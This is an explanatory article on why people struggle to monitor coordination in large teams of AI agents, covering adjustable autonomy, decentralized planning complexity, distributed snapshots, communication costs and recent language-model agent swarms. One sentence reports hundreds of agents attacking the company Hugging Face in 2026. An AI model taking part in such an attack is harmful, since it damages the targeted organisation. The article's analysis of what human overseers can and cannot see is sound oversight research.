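# Overseeing large teams of AI agents: why people cannot monitor their coordination, and how teams can hand decisions to people

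## What is a large agent team, and what is claimed about overseeing one?

An agent team is a group of agents that work on a joint task. Each agent has its own information and can act without waiting for a central command. The agents may be robots, people, ordinary computer programs or language models with access to tools. Researchers have studied such teams since at least the 1990s, often with disaster response or unmanned aircraft in mind. In 2026, AI companies run teams of thousands of language-model agents.

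People who run a team like this usually want some say in how its members work together. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) argued that nobody can influence how a large team works together by watching it, and that the team must instead find the decisions that need a person and bring them to one. They call it adjustable autonomy when agents change, case by case, how much they decide for themselves.

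### Plans, roles and proxies

Suppose fires have broken out all over a city, and several hundred firefighters, robots, drones and vehicles are responding as one team. *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination*, a 2005 conference paper by Xu, Scerri and colleagues, uses the example of a fire to show how a team can write down its work. The team keeps a library of plans. Each plan consists of a sub-goal, the conditions under which the plan applies, the roles it needs and the team's reward for success. In the example, the sub-goal is to fight a fire at location X. The plan starts when there is both a fire alarm and smoke at X, and success is worth 100 points.

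The plan has three roles. The driver must know how to drive the fire truck and must have the truck, which nobody else can use meanwhile. Fighting the fire takes training, a hose and water. Anyone with breathing equipment can search for victims. A role is one task in a team plan, represented as a separate item that members can assign, track and cancel. This makes it much easier for a member to notice that nobody has taken on the search for ten minutes than if the search were only a line inside one large program.

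Firefighters have other work to do, so something else has to keep track of who is doing what. In *Team Oriented Programming and Proxy Agents*, Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues (2003) gave this work to proxies, programs that are each attached to one team member, human or machine, and handle that member's routine coordination with the others. In the burning city, a firefighter's proxy might run on her radio. It would tell the other proxies that she has taken the search role at X, and offer her another role when she finishes.

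Which room she searches first is a task decision, a choice within her own role. Coordination decisions are about how the team works together. Examples are giving up on a warehouse to send its truck to a hospital, giving her search role to a robot, and dropping one of two plans that turn out to concern the same fire. She can usually make a task decision well from what she can see herself, but judging a coordination decision requires knowing about other members, such as whether a second truck is nearer to the hospital and what would happen to the people relying on that truck.

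### Why large teams run on rules of thumb

Computing the best plan for the whole team in advance, which might avoid most of these decisions, is too hard in a precise sense.

The simplest model is the Markov decision process, in which one agent sees the exact state of the world at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and time, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. In the partially observable version, the agent's observations give only partial information about the state, so its policy must give an action for every possible history of observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended this version to several agents. Each agent must act using only its own history of observations, while the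 reward depends on what all of them do.

Even tiny cases have an enormous number of candidate solutions. Suppose two agents each receive one of two possible observations per step and choose between two actions, for ten steps. Each agent can meet 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different observation histories, so it has 2^2,046 possible policies, a number with more than 600 digits. The number of joint policies for the pair is the square of that.

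The large number of candidates alone doesn't rule out a shortcut, but a theorem by Bernstein and colleagues limits how fast any shortcut can be. Even with only two agents, the problem is complete for the complexity class nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with partial information, exact methods need only exponential time.

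The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other saw. The pair is penalized if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for instance because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, worked out beforehand. The problem is hard because each agent's rule has to fit whatever the other might have seen, much as it would for firefighters in separate buildings.

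This result concerns the worst case, and some teams face easier problems. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified easier classes of the problem, including some in which each agent's actions do not affect the others' situations or observations, and gave two algorithms that solve useful classes in polynomial time. A fire team does not fit the independent classes well, because sending a truck to one fire leaves fewer for the others. They also found that letting agents communicate can improve performance but did not lower the worst-case difficulty of any class they considered.

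Large teams therefore rely on heuristics, rules that usually work. Xu and colleagues represent every role, resource and piece of information as a token, which a member either keeps or passes to one of a few acquaintances. A member who knew where every token was could calculate the best move, but Xu and colleagues say that only small teams can have such knowledge, and that calculating the best move from a partial view takes too long to be practical. Each member instead keeps a table of guesses about which acquaintance is the best recipient for a token. If the chances for its three acquaintances are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it passes the token to the first. The guesses improve with experience, because an acquaintance that refused one role will probably refuse a similar one. A member accepts a role if its ability exceeds the token's threshold, which drops as members pass the role on without accepting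 it.

Passing role tokens this way is fast and uses few resources, but it doesn't guarantee that every role is filled. A token stops after a fixed maximum number of hops, even if it hasn't reached a suitable team member, so somebody usually takes the search role at X, but occasionally nobody does.

### The argument of 2004

In the 2004 paper, Scerri and colleagues gave several reasons for having a person make some of these decisions instead of relying on better rules. Some coordination decisions, such as letting one building burn to save another, carry moral or political weight, and a person should have authority over them. A person may also have experience that the agents lack, or information that never reached them. For example, the mayor's office may know that the hospital was evacuated an hour ago. More capable agents weaken the argument from experience, and better connections weaken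 the argument from information, but neither affects the argument from authority.

Two people commanded a simulated team of 80 flying munitions, which are aircraft that search for targets and can strike them. The commanders could not make every decision for 80 aircraft, so something had to select the decisions that reached them.

The argument for leaving that selection to the team runs as follows:

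1. No member of a large team knows the complete coordination state, that is, everything that describes how the team is working together at one moment: who does what, which plans are active, who waits for whom, what each member knows.
2. Keeping anyone fully informed of that state would take too much communication.
3. A person could not make sense of the full state anyway.
4. So the team must find the decisions that need a person, in a distributed way, with members working from what they know locally, and hand them over.

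Handing a decision over means passing on the right to make it. The conclusion concerns a person who wants to improve the coordination pre-emptively, before a failure shows. A person can react to a visible failure while knowing very little about the team. For example, if a building is on fire and no truck has come, somebody can telephone. But suppose three crews are all counting on the same truck for the next hour. Each crew is on schedule and would report that all is well. To prevent the conflict, a person has to combine facts held by three different members while nothing looks wrong.

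The obvious remedy for the problem in the first step is to send everything to one place. The second step is that this costs too much, but communication is much cheaper now than it was in 2004. The third step therefore matters more, because if it is true, a person could not use a complete picture even if it were delivered for free.

The move to the fourth step is the weakest part of the argument. The first three steps, if true, mean that a person can't follow everything, but a person might still follow a good summary, or a program outside the team might watch on the person's behalf. The fourth step also assumes that local information is good enough to reveal a problem. If none of the three crews can tell from where it is that something is wrong with the truck, none of them will hand over a decision.

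Scerri and colleagues' design represented coordination tasks as roles, so that team members could reason about whether the coordination was working. They planned in advance who would be responsible for each decision and when it would be passed on, because a fire keeps burning while a commander decides what to do. A small mobile program carried each decision around the team until a person answered or the program made the decision itself.

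### Agent teams in 2026

Large agent teams were partly an aspiration around 2005. *Techniques and Directions for Building Very Large Agent Teams* (Scerri, Giampapa and Sycara, 2005) reported teams of hundreds of cooperating agents, and tests of specific behaviours among tens of thousands.

Language-model teams have since reached that scale on real work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is an average of between eight and nine messages a second. Nobody had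 independently verified the proof when it was announced, but the question of oversight depends very little on whether the proof is correct.

People did make coordination decisions in this project. OpenAI recounts that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. After seeing the result, the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. It also encouraged separate groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and spread them. These decisions concerned whole groups and were prompted by a result anyone could see, so nobody needed to know which agent was waiting for which to make them.

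It isn't clear that teams need to be this large. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In tests that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time. A September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley suggests that teams can offer more than speed. On some benchmarks they beat single agents that had ample time, and the single agent failed one task altogether. If larger teams are mostly just faster, they are still harder to supervise, because they make coordination decisions within a day or two that a small team would spread over a week.

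These teams commonly have either an orchestrating agent that divides the work and directs subordinates, or a group of peers who organise the work among themselves. Moore (2025) describes the usual trade-off in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*. Central control makes it easier to optimise the whole system, but everything depends on the central agent, which can be overwhelmed by too many reports from its subordinates. Peers cope better when a member fails, but have more trouble staying coherent as the group grows. Many real systems mix the two forms.

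The peer form has gained ground because developers now train for it. Understanding AI describes OpenAI models that learn alongside other agents, have tools for messaging them and make up their own structures to suit the task, whereas the company's 2025 designs had a formal hierarchy. Hundreds of such agents divided up the work among themselves when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, admits he had expected that people would have to organise agent teams carefully, but the models learned to do it instead. They don't always do it well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* reports that fifty agents given that task in the game drifted into bureaucracy, and four of them took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one block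 of wheat. This is one anecdote from one trial, but any person would have cut this coordination failure short if they had been watching those four agents out of the fifty.

The 2004 argument can apply even to an orchestrated team, where the agent at the top hands out the work and ought to know who is doing what. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a team of this kind built by the coding company Cursor. Planner agents only break a goal into smaller and smaller tasks, and worker agents only carry them out, so no agent has to keep the whole job in view. Cursor still found pairs of planners that, unaware of each other, were building the same thing in different places and in different ways. To fix this, Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents, with links from the code to the decision behind it. Planners that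 did know about each other caused even more trouble, because they blocked one another with competing edits.

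## Why does no member or observer know the state of the whole team?

When two of Cursor's planners built the same thing in different places, each knew what it was building but not that the other was building it too. Much of a team's coordination state similarly depends on combining what different agents know. If agent A is waiting for a file from agent B and B has dropped the task, A knows that it is waiting and B knows that it has stopped, but neither knows that A is waiting for a file that will never arrive.

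The state of a team is distributed among its members, so no member can see all of it. An observer could collect each member's part once and put the parts together if the state never changed, but in a working team it keeps changing while the reports travel, so the combined account describes the past.

### Facts that no single member knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, formalized the first obstacle by defining four levels of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact (D) if anyone who pooled all the members' knowledge could work the fact out. The next level requires at least one member to know the fact (S), and the level above that requires every member to know it (E). The strongest is common knowledge (C), in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each level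 implies the weaker ones (C ⇒ E ⇒ S ⇒ D), but the reverse does not hold when the members have separate memories and communicate over a network.

Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which members wait for one another in a circle and none can continue. The group has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any member knows about it, because the facts that reveal it are spread among the members. An algorithm that detects the deadlock combines those facts so that at least one member knows.

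The three fire crews counting on one truck also have distributed knowledge of their conflict, since their plans taken together imply it. But pooling what members know only helps if they have all the necessary facts between them. If only the mayor's office, which is outside the team, knows that the hospital is empty, the team doesn't have even distributed knowledge of it.

In large, spread-out human teams, too, individuals can have only partial views of the situation. For such teams, the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* reports criticism of many psychologists' explanation that good teamwork comes from a mental model all the members share.

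### Why reports are out of date

To illustrate the second obstacle with invented numbers, suppose a team has 80 agents, each agent's state changes every 30 seconds, and a report takes 10 seconds to reach the observer. The team's state then changes about 2.7 times a second (80/30). Reports of the last 10 seconds' changes are still on their way, so the observer is always missing about 27 changes. With 1,200 agents at the same rates, the observer is missing about 400.

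In both teams, a third of the entries are out of date, so an observer who asks about one agent will get a current answer two times out of three. But coordination questions usually concern several agents. If the agents change independently, the chance that the entries for three given agents are all current is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The observer also can't tell from the picture which entries are out of date.

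These figures depend on the ratio of the delay to the time between changes. If each of the 80 agents changed only once every ten minutes, the observer would be missing one or two changes, which hardly matters. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, uses the same ratio to define a distributed system as one in which message delay is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process.

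Lamport also showed that such a system may have no single order of events. He defined one event as having "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt. If a happened before b, and b before c, then a also happened before c. These rules give only a partial order, because they leave some pairs of events unordered. The events in such a pair are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. *Decoupling Correctness from Policy* (2025) points out that two observers can therefore put concurrent events in different orders without violating causality.

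*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which language-model agents review code. A testing agent reports that a change has passed, and the report reaches the agent that decides whether to merge the change. Another test then fails, but the deciding agent merges the change before news of the failure arrives. The agent has followed its rule correctly, based on everything that had reached it. But in a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a person reading the log later might conclude that the agent ignored a failed test.

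Good clocks remove part of this difficulty. Lamport puts the error of an ordinary crystal clock at around one part in a million, so two of them drift apart by less than a fifth of a second a day. If agents take seconds over each step, timestamps will put nearly all their actions in the right order. Cursor logged its agents' messages and actions with timestamps so that its engineers could replay whole sessions. It is therefore quite feasible to reconstruct what a team did, but someone who wants to step in during the run still has only the reports that have arrived.

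### Taking a snapshot of a moving team

An observer could settle for a consistent picture of the team's recent past instead of its present, but asking each member in turn doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a team has one truck, which P is about to send by road to Q. If P reports having the truck and then sends it, and the observer checks the road next, the observer will count two trucks. The observer will count none if it checks the road before P sends the truck, and checks P and Q while the truck is on the way.

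Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, found a way around this that needs no shared clock and doesn't interrupt the work. Their method assumes that every message arrives, and that messages from one member to another arrive in the order sent. In their two-process example, retold here with two agents, P is working and will soon need a file that Q is writing.

1. P records its own state, "working", and sends Q a marker, a special message with no effect on the work.
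2. P sends the question "Is the file ready?" and begins to wait.
3. Q, which has not yet received the marker, finishes the file and sends "The file is ready."
4. P receives this and goes back to work. Because P has recorded its own state but has had no marker from Q, it also records the message as one that was in transit.
5. The marker reaches Q ahead of the question. Q records its state as "finished" and the channel from P as empty, and sends a marker back.
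6. P receives Q's marker and closes its record of the channel from Q.

The table compares the snapshot with the states that the pair really passed through, leaving out the markers.

| Moment | P | Q | In transit to Q | In transit to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | working | writing | nothing | nothing |
| P has asked | waiting | writing | question | nothing |
| Q has finished | waiting | finished | question | "ready" |
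| P has the answer | working | finished | question | nothing |
| **Snapshot** | working | finished | nothing | "ready" |

The snapshot matches none of the states the pair was actually in, but the pair would have passed through it if Q had finished a moment before P asked. Chandy and Lamport proved that a team could always have got from its state at the start of the recording to the snapshot, and from the snapshot to its state at the end.

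In the proof, each event counts as "before" or "after" depending on whether it happened before or after its member recorded its state. Suppose an "after" event is immediately followed by a "before" event. The two must belong to different members. The second can't be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because the marker would have arrived ahead of that message and made the receipt an "after" event too. So the two events can swap places without affecting anything else. After enough swaps, all the "before" events come first, and the snapshot is the team's state just after the last of them.

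This makes snapshots reliable for detecting conditions that persist once they arise, such as a deadlock or the end of all work. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the team was deadlocked by the time the recording ended. If it doesn't, the team was not deadlocked when the recording began, but it may be now.

There is no such guarantee for conditions that come and go. The snapshot above, for example, shows P working while Q's answer was on its way, which was never true.

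A will wait for B's abandoned file until somebody intervenes, so a snapshot will show this. It will also show the conflict over the truck if the crews stick to their plans until told otherwise, but if they revise their plans freely, it may show a conflict that has already ended or never existed. Snapshots therefore work best on teams that are already stuck, whereas Scerri and colleagues wanted people to be able to step in earlier.

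### What language-model agents add

A snapshot also requires each member to be able to record its own state in a form others can use. A language-model agent's working state is mostly in its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for teams of its coding agent, each teammate has its own context window. This is partly deliberate. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani considers it an advantage that the testing agent's context contains testing and not a three-hour planning discussion. But if the planners agreed in that discussion to drop a feature, the tester may keep testing it.

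Information loses detail as it passes between context windows. Anthropic's documentation also describes subagents, helpers that return their results to the main agent as summaries. If a summary omits a subagent's doubt, the main agent may never see it. The meaning of messages can also drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any single step, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

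An agent can even lose part of its own history. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites a catalogue of failures drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. In 2.8% of them, an agent unexpectedly lost part of its context and went back to an earlier version of the work. An honest report from such an agent about its state will still be wrong.

Agents also have intentions that they haven't yet acted on. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models agents that share a memory and have a generation phase, in which an agent works out what it will write and which tools it will call. During that phase, the plan is not in the shared memory. An observer with a conventional program's code could often predict its next step from an old report. This works less well for agents that generate and revise their courses of action while running, as Foster (2026) describes them in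 *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*.

These problems affect even very small teams. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave twenty programming subtasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model. In one experiment they assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in the other the agents chose their own and talked to each other about it. Agents that chose for themselves edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files their teammates had written, and started writing functions before the functions they depended on existed. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments.

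The comparison doesn't show how many of those failures came from missing information, since an agent may also ignore what a teammate told it. Fixed assignments remove one source of stale information, because who does what never changes. But they also meant that the slowest agent held up its teammates for longer, since no other agent could take over its work.

### What a shared task board records

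In theory, a team can avoid this problem completely by keeping its state in a shared database or on a task board. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share a common memory, and all their knowledge rests on its contents, then D, S, E and C coincide, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents don't meet the second condition, because most of what an agent knows is in its own context window.

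Real boards record much less than that. The shared task list in Anthropic's agent teams marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. It also records which tasks depend on which, and no agent can claim a task until the ones it depends on are complete. A file lock keeps two agents from claiming the same task at once.

The list is fully reliable about which agent has claimed a task, because agents claim tasks by writing on it. But it shows whether anyone is doing the work only if the agents keep it up to date. If B stops without updating the list, its task stays "in progress" and A keeps waiting. Cursor had this problem when its agents coordinated through a shared file. Some agents held their locks for too long or failed to release them, so a task could look taken when nobody was working on it.

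A board also omits any connection that nobody has entered. If two planners were building the same thing under different names, the board would show two separate tasks and no sign of a problem. In Anthropic's teams, messages go to separate mailboxes, and agents without the task tools coordinate through messages alone. Lamport used a phone call to illustrate the problem this can cause. Someone enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the call. The same error can occur when an agent posts a change and then messages a colleague, who posts another, unless the message includes the first entry's timestamp so that the second can be given a later one.

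Even the shared part needs rules about when one agent's entry becomes visible to the others. In March, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) reported that nobody had formally defined such rules for teams of agents. In June, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* catalogued the possible errors, though its model doesn't directly mirror any one deployed system.

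Boards made for people have similar gaps. Claude Code's agent view shows each session as one row with its name, its latest status or question, and a time. A person must open the session to read the full conversation. Anthropic recommends the view for several independent tasks, which have the fewest connections for a person to miss.

Teams can record far more than a three-state list can hold. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working in shared threads, so that anyone can pick up where another left off. These threads can preserve the reasons for a decision and the doubts about it. But they still don't contain what an agent hasn't written down yet, and they only help members who have read them.

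## What would it cost to share the full coordination state?

Keeping up with a large team's threads and boards takes a lot of reading. The amount depends on how many members need updates, how often things change and how long each report is.

### Counting messages and text

Suppose a team has n agents and each agent's state changes r times a second. If agents report every change to one central observer, the observer receives nr messages a second. If they report every change to every other agent, each change requires n − 1 copies, so the team sends n(n − 1)r messages a second. The table uses the rate assumed earlier, one change per agent every 30 seconds.

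| Updates per second | 80 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| To one observer | 2.7 | 40 |
| To every member | 211 | about 48,000 |

The larger team has 15 times as many agents, so its observer gets 15 times as many updates, but informing everyone takes 228 times as many. All four figures are proportional to r, so they would be one-twentieth as large if each agent changed once every ten minutes.

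A radio channel or message board would let an agent send each update once instead of 1,199 times, but every other member would still have to read it.

Language models read text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. (These are unrelated to the tokens that Xu and colleagues' agents pass to each other.) Suppose an update has 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters. Then 48,000 updates a second would be about 100 megabytes a second, which a data centre's network can carry but firefighters' radios could not. Reading the updates is harder than sending them, because a model has to process every token. A single model following all 1,200 agents would take in 20,000 tokens a second, or 72 million an hour.

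The next table compares this with shorter and longer reports. The price of one dollar per million tokens is a round number for illustration.

| What each of 1,200 agents sends at every change | Tokens read per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token status, to one observer | 2.9 million | $3 |
| 500-token update, to one observer | 72 million | $72 |
| Its whole context of 100,000 tokens, to one observer | 14.4 billion | $14,400 |
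| 500-token update, to every member | 86 billion | $86,000 |

A company that can run 1,200 agents can probably afford the cost in the second row. But those updates would fill a context window of one million tokens in 50 seconds, so the model would have to discard or condense what it read a minute earlier.

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) assumed that the team had reliable, high-bandwidth links, so weak radios can't be the reason for their claim that full information takes too much communication. In related work, Scerri, Xu and colleagues (2007) did name bandwidth as the reason large numbers of unmanned aircraft are difficult to coordinate. With good links, the 2004 claim is wrong about short status reports to one centre, which require almost no resources. It still holds for sharing the full state and for keeping every member informed, because somebody has to process all that text.

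Short reports have a different weakness, because somebody must decide in advance what goes into them. Suppose three crews are counting on the same truck. They could reveal the conflict in 20 tokens each if the report had a field for vehicles needed in the next hour. If it only had a field for progress, the conflict would stay hidden because all three would report that they were on schedule.

### Deciding whether a message is worth sending

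Agents can also decide case by case what to share. In STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe described in 1997, an agent that learns that the team has reached a goal tells the others if p × m > c, where p is the probability that some of them won't notice, m is what the team loses if they carry on, and c is what the team loses by sending the message.

Suppose a crew has put out a fire, and there is a 30% chance that a second crew on its way there won't notice. If a wasted trip takes 20 minutes, the expected loss from silence is six minutes, so a radio message that takes one minute is worth sending. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 24 seconds and the crew should stay silent.

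Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, tested this rule on two simulated helicopters. An escort and a transport fly to the same destination, with an enemy radar somewhere along the way. The transport flies low and at half speed to avoid detection. Once it knows that the escort has destroyed the radar, it can fly normally. It may notice by itself, or the escort can send it a message, which carries a penalty. Pynadath and Tambe varied how easily the transport notices and how large the penalty is, which gave 121 versions of the problem.

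They measured how much reward each policy lost compared with an escort that made the best choice at the moment it destroyed the radar. An escort that always reported lost 0.161 on average, and one that never reported lost 0.160. With STEAM's rule, the escort lost 0.063 or 0.083, depending on the penalty the rule used for a coordination failure. The near tie between always and never reporting depends on the range of costs they chose, since always reporting is best when messages are free. Still, it shows that a team can lose as much by communicating too much as by staying silent.

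STEAM's rule was still cruder than it needed to be. In any one version of the problem, it had the escort either always report or never report, but even a message that carries a high penalty is worth sending if the transport still has a long way to go. In some versions, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and see whether the transport sped up. If it did, the transport already knew, and the escort did not need to send the message.

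In a team of language models, c should include the tokens that recipients read. A 500-token message adds 500 tokens of reading if it goes to one agent, but about 600,000 if it goes to all 1,199 others. Knowing who needs the message would therefore save the team a lot of reading, but that information is part of the coordination state the agent lacks, so it has to guess. It also has to guess p, which depends on what the other agents have already noticed.

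### How much communication simplifies planning

Communication also affects how hard it is to work out the team's best plan. Computer scientists group problems into classes by how much time or memory they take to solve. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows polynomially with their size. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, contains those for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

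Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a team without communication is NEXP-complete. Pynadath and Tambe then allowed the team to send messages and got the results below, where each entry names the complexity class for which the planning problem is complete.

| Messages | Every agent sees the whole state | Agents' observations together reveal the state | Even together, they leave it uncertain |
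|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Costly | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE |

Free messages help because they let agents tell each other everything they observe. This never hurts the team, since a fully informed team can always act as a less informed one would have. Once all the agents have the same information, planning for the team is like planning for a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief about the state.

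Letting agents send messages doesn't make coordination easier in the worst case if each message carries a penalty. In some problems the penalty is so high that sending a message is never worthwhile, so an algorithm that solved every problem with penalized messages would also solve every problem without messages. This is also why Goldman and Zilberstein, who included a penalty for communication, found that messages left the worst-case difficulty unchanged. They also found that agents who can communicate directly can achieve the best possible control by sending only their own observations.

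The middle column shows how little it helps if one member knows everything but can't pass it on. Bernstein and colleagues proved their result for that column by taking a hard problem for two agents and adding a third, which sees the entire state but has only one action and no influence on anything. The agents' combined observations now reveal the state, yet the problem is as hard as before. (For teams of just two agents, they left the question open.)

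Even the problems marked P may be impractical to solve. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of possible world states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, 80 agents with ten possible states each have 10^80 joint states. "Free" is also a strong assumption, since it means that taking in everyone's observations uses no time or other resources.

### Cheaper ways to share, and what they lose

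The simplest way to save money is to report only what has changed. If 500 tokens of a 100,000-token context are new, sending just those reduces the observer's bill in the earlier example from $14,400 an hour to $72. The observer then has to piece together the full state from these updates, and if it misses one, its picture stays wrong until a full report arrives. An agent that has crashed also looks the same as one with nothing new to report. Regular "still here" messages and an occasional full report solve most of these problems at a modest cost.

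A hierarchy of summaries reduces how much any one reader takes in. Suppose the 1,200 agents report in groups of ten to 120 leads, the leads report in groups of ten to 12 coordinators, and the coordinators report to one observer. If each of them sends 500 tokens every 30 seconds, the observer reads 200 tokens a second instead of the 20,000 it would read if every agent reported to it directly. Total reading rises by about 11%, but no reader takes in more than 200 tokens a second.

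Passing reports up through levels of leads delays news and loses detail. If each level waits for its next report, news can be a minute and a half old by the time it reaches the top. If the three crews that need the truck report to three different leads, each lead will correctly report that its crews are on schedule, and the first level of reports will omit the conflict. Grouping agents that depend on each other helps, but it requires knowing which agents depend on which. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) points out that a full table of these links grows with the square of the number of agents. It suggests dropping the weak links and clustering the agents first. Clusters made in advance may be wrong within hours if the work changes.

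With gossip, each agent regularly passes its news to one other agent, often chosen at random, which then passes it on. At one round a second, 1,200 agents send 1,200 messages a second instead of 48,000. The number of agents that know an item can at most double in each round, so it takes at least 11 rounds to reach everyone, and usually more because some agents receive it twice. Gossip needs no central point and keeps working when agents fail. But it reduces only the sending, because if every agent is to know everything, each must still read about 40 new updates a second, bundled into fewer, longer messages.

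The routed tokens of Xu and colleagues avoid that by not requiring every member to know everything. Each member only needs a good guess about which acquaintance should get a token next. In one of their examples, a member with five acquaintances starts with chances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and updates them based on the tokens it has already received.

1. An earlier, related token came through the second acquaintance, so the member multiplies that chance by 1.2, to 0.48.
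2. Another earlier token suggests that the third acquaintance is a poor choice, so the member multiplies that chance by 0.4, to 0.08.
3. The token itself came from the fifth acquaintance, so the member reduces that chance to almost nothing.
4. After rescaling the chances to add up to one, the second acquaintance has 0.56 and gets the token.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a simulated team of 400 unmanned aircraft, each with four acquaintances on average. The team had 50 plans with four roles each, and an aircraft needed a token for the airspace before it could carry out a role. Learning from all types of token almost doubled the team's reward compared with passing tokens at random. The number of messages per agent stayed roughly constant for teams of 200 to 800, so the total grew linearly with team size rather than quadratically.

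*Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (Scerri, Xu and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier design that also delivered information to selected members and divided the team into subteams that changed over time. Neither design gives anyone an overall picture. A piece of information can also run out of hops before it reaches the one member who needs it, and neither the sender nor that member will know. This is acceptable for assigning roles, because somebody may notice an unfilled role. Losing a warning that two plans conflict is worse, because both plans will continue.

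### What coordination costs language-model teams

Language-model agents use the same token budget for coordination and reasoning. *PACE* (2026) calculates how much is left for reasoning when K agents talk for T rounds with a total budget of B tokens. If each agent uses C tokens on instructions and repeated message history, each model call has (B − KC)/(KT) tokens left. For example, if B is 100,000 and C is 2,000, a single agent making one call has 98,000 tokens for reasoning. Ten agents talking for five rounds have 1,600 per call, and fifty agents have none. A larger budget solves this, but a single agent should then get the same larger budget when the two are compared.

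Much of the text that agents read is useless to them. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five agents reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29–38% of those tokens were redundant context for agents that did not act on it.

The largest of these tests, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), required agents to share information. It divided the data for a computing problem equally among the agents, and every agent had to give the answer for the full dataset. In one task, each agent holds some numbers and must report the maximum across all agents. The test included 1,620 runs, covering 30 tasks, teams of 2 to 100 agents, three models and three ways of communicating. For comparison, a single agent received all the data at once.

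With the model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two agents lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80–100% of it on the two harder groups of tasks. No team of 50 or more agents solved the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread over the whole team. When one agent could collect everyone's partial results, the strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still succeeded more than 40% of the time with 100 agents. Larger teams also sent fewer messages per pair of agents, even on tasks that required everyone's data.

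Liu and colleagues argue that the agents usually had the information but failed to combine it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% with partial credit, but only 62% of its answers were fully correct. This evidence is indirect because partial credit measures how close the answers were, not what information the agents had received. If they are right, sharing the full state with every agent would solve only part of the problem.

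The test is more demanding than most real work, which rarely requires every member to know the whole result. It also used open-weight models from 2025, which are well behind those companies now use for large teams. The percentages have probably improved since, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the team's size.

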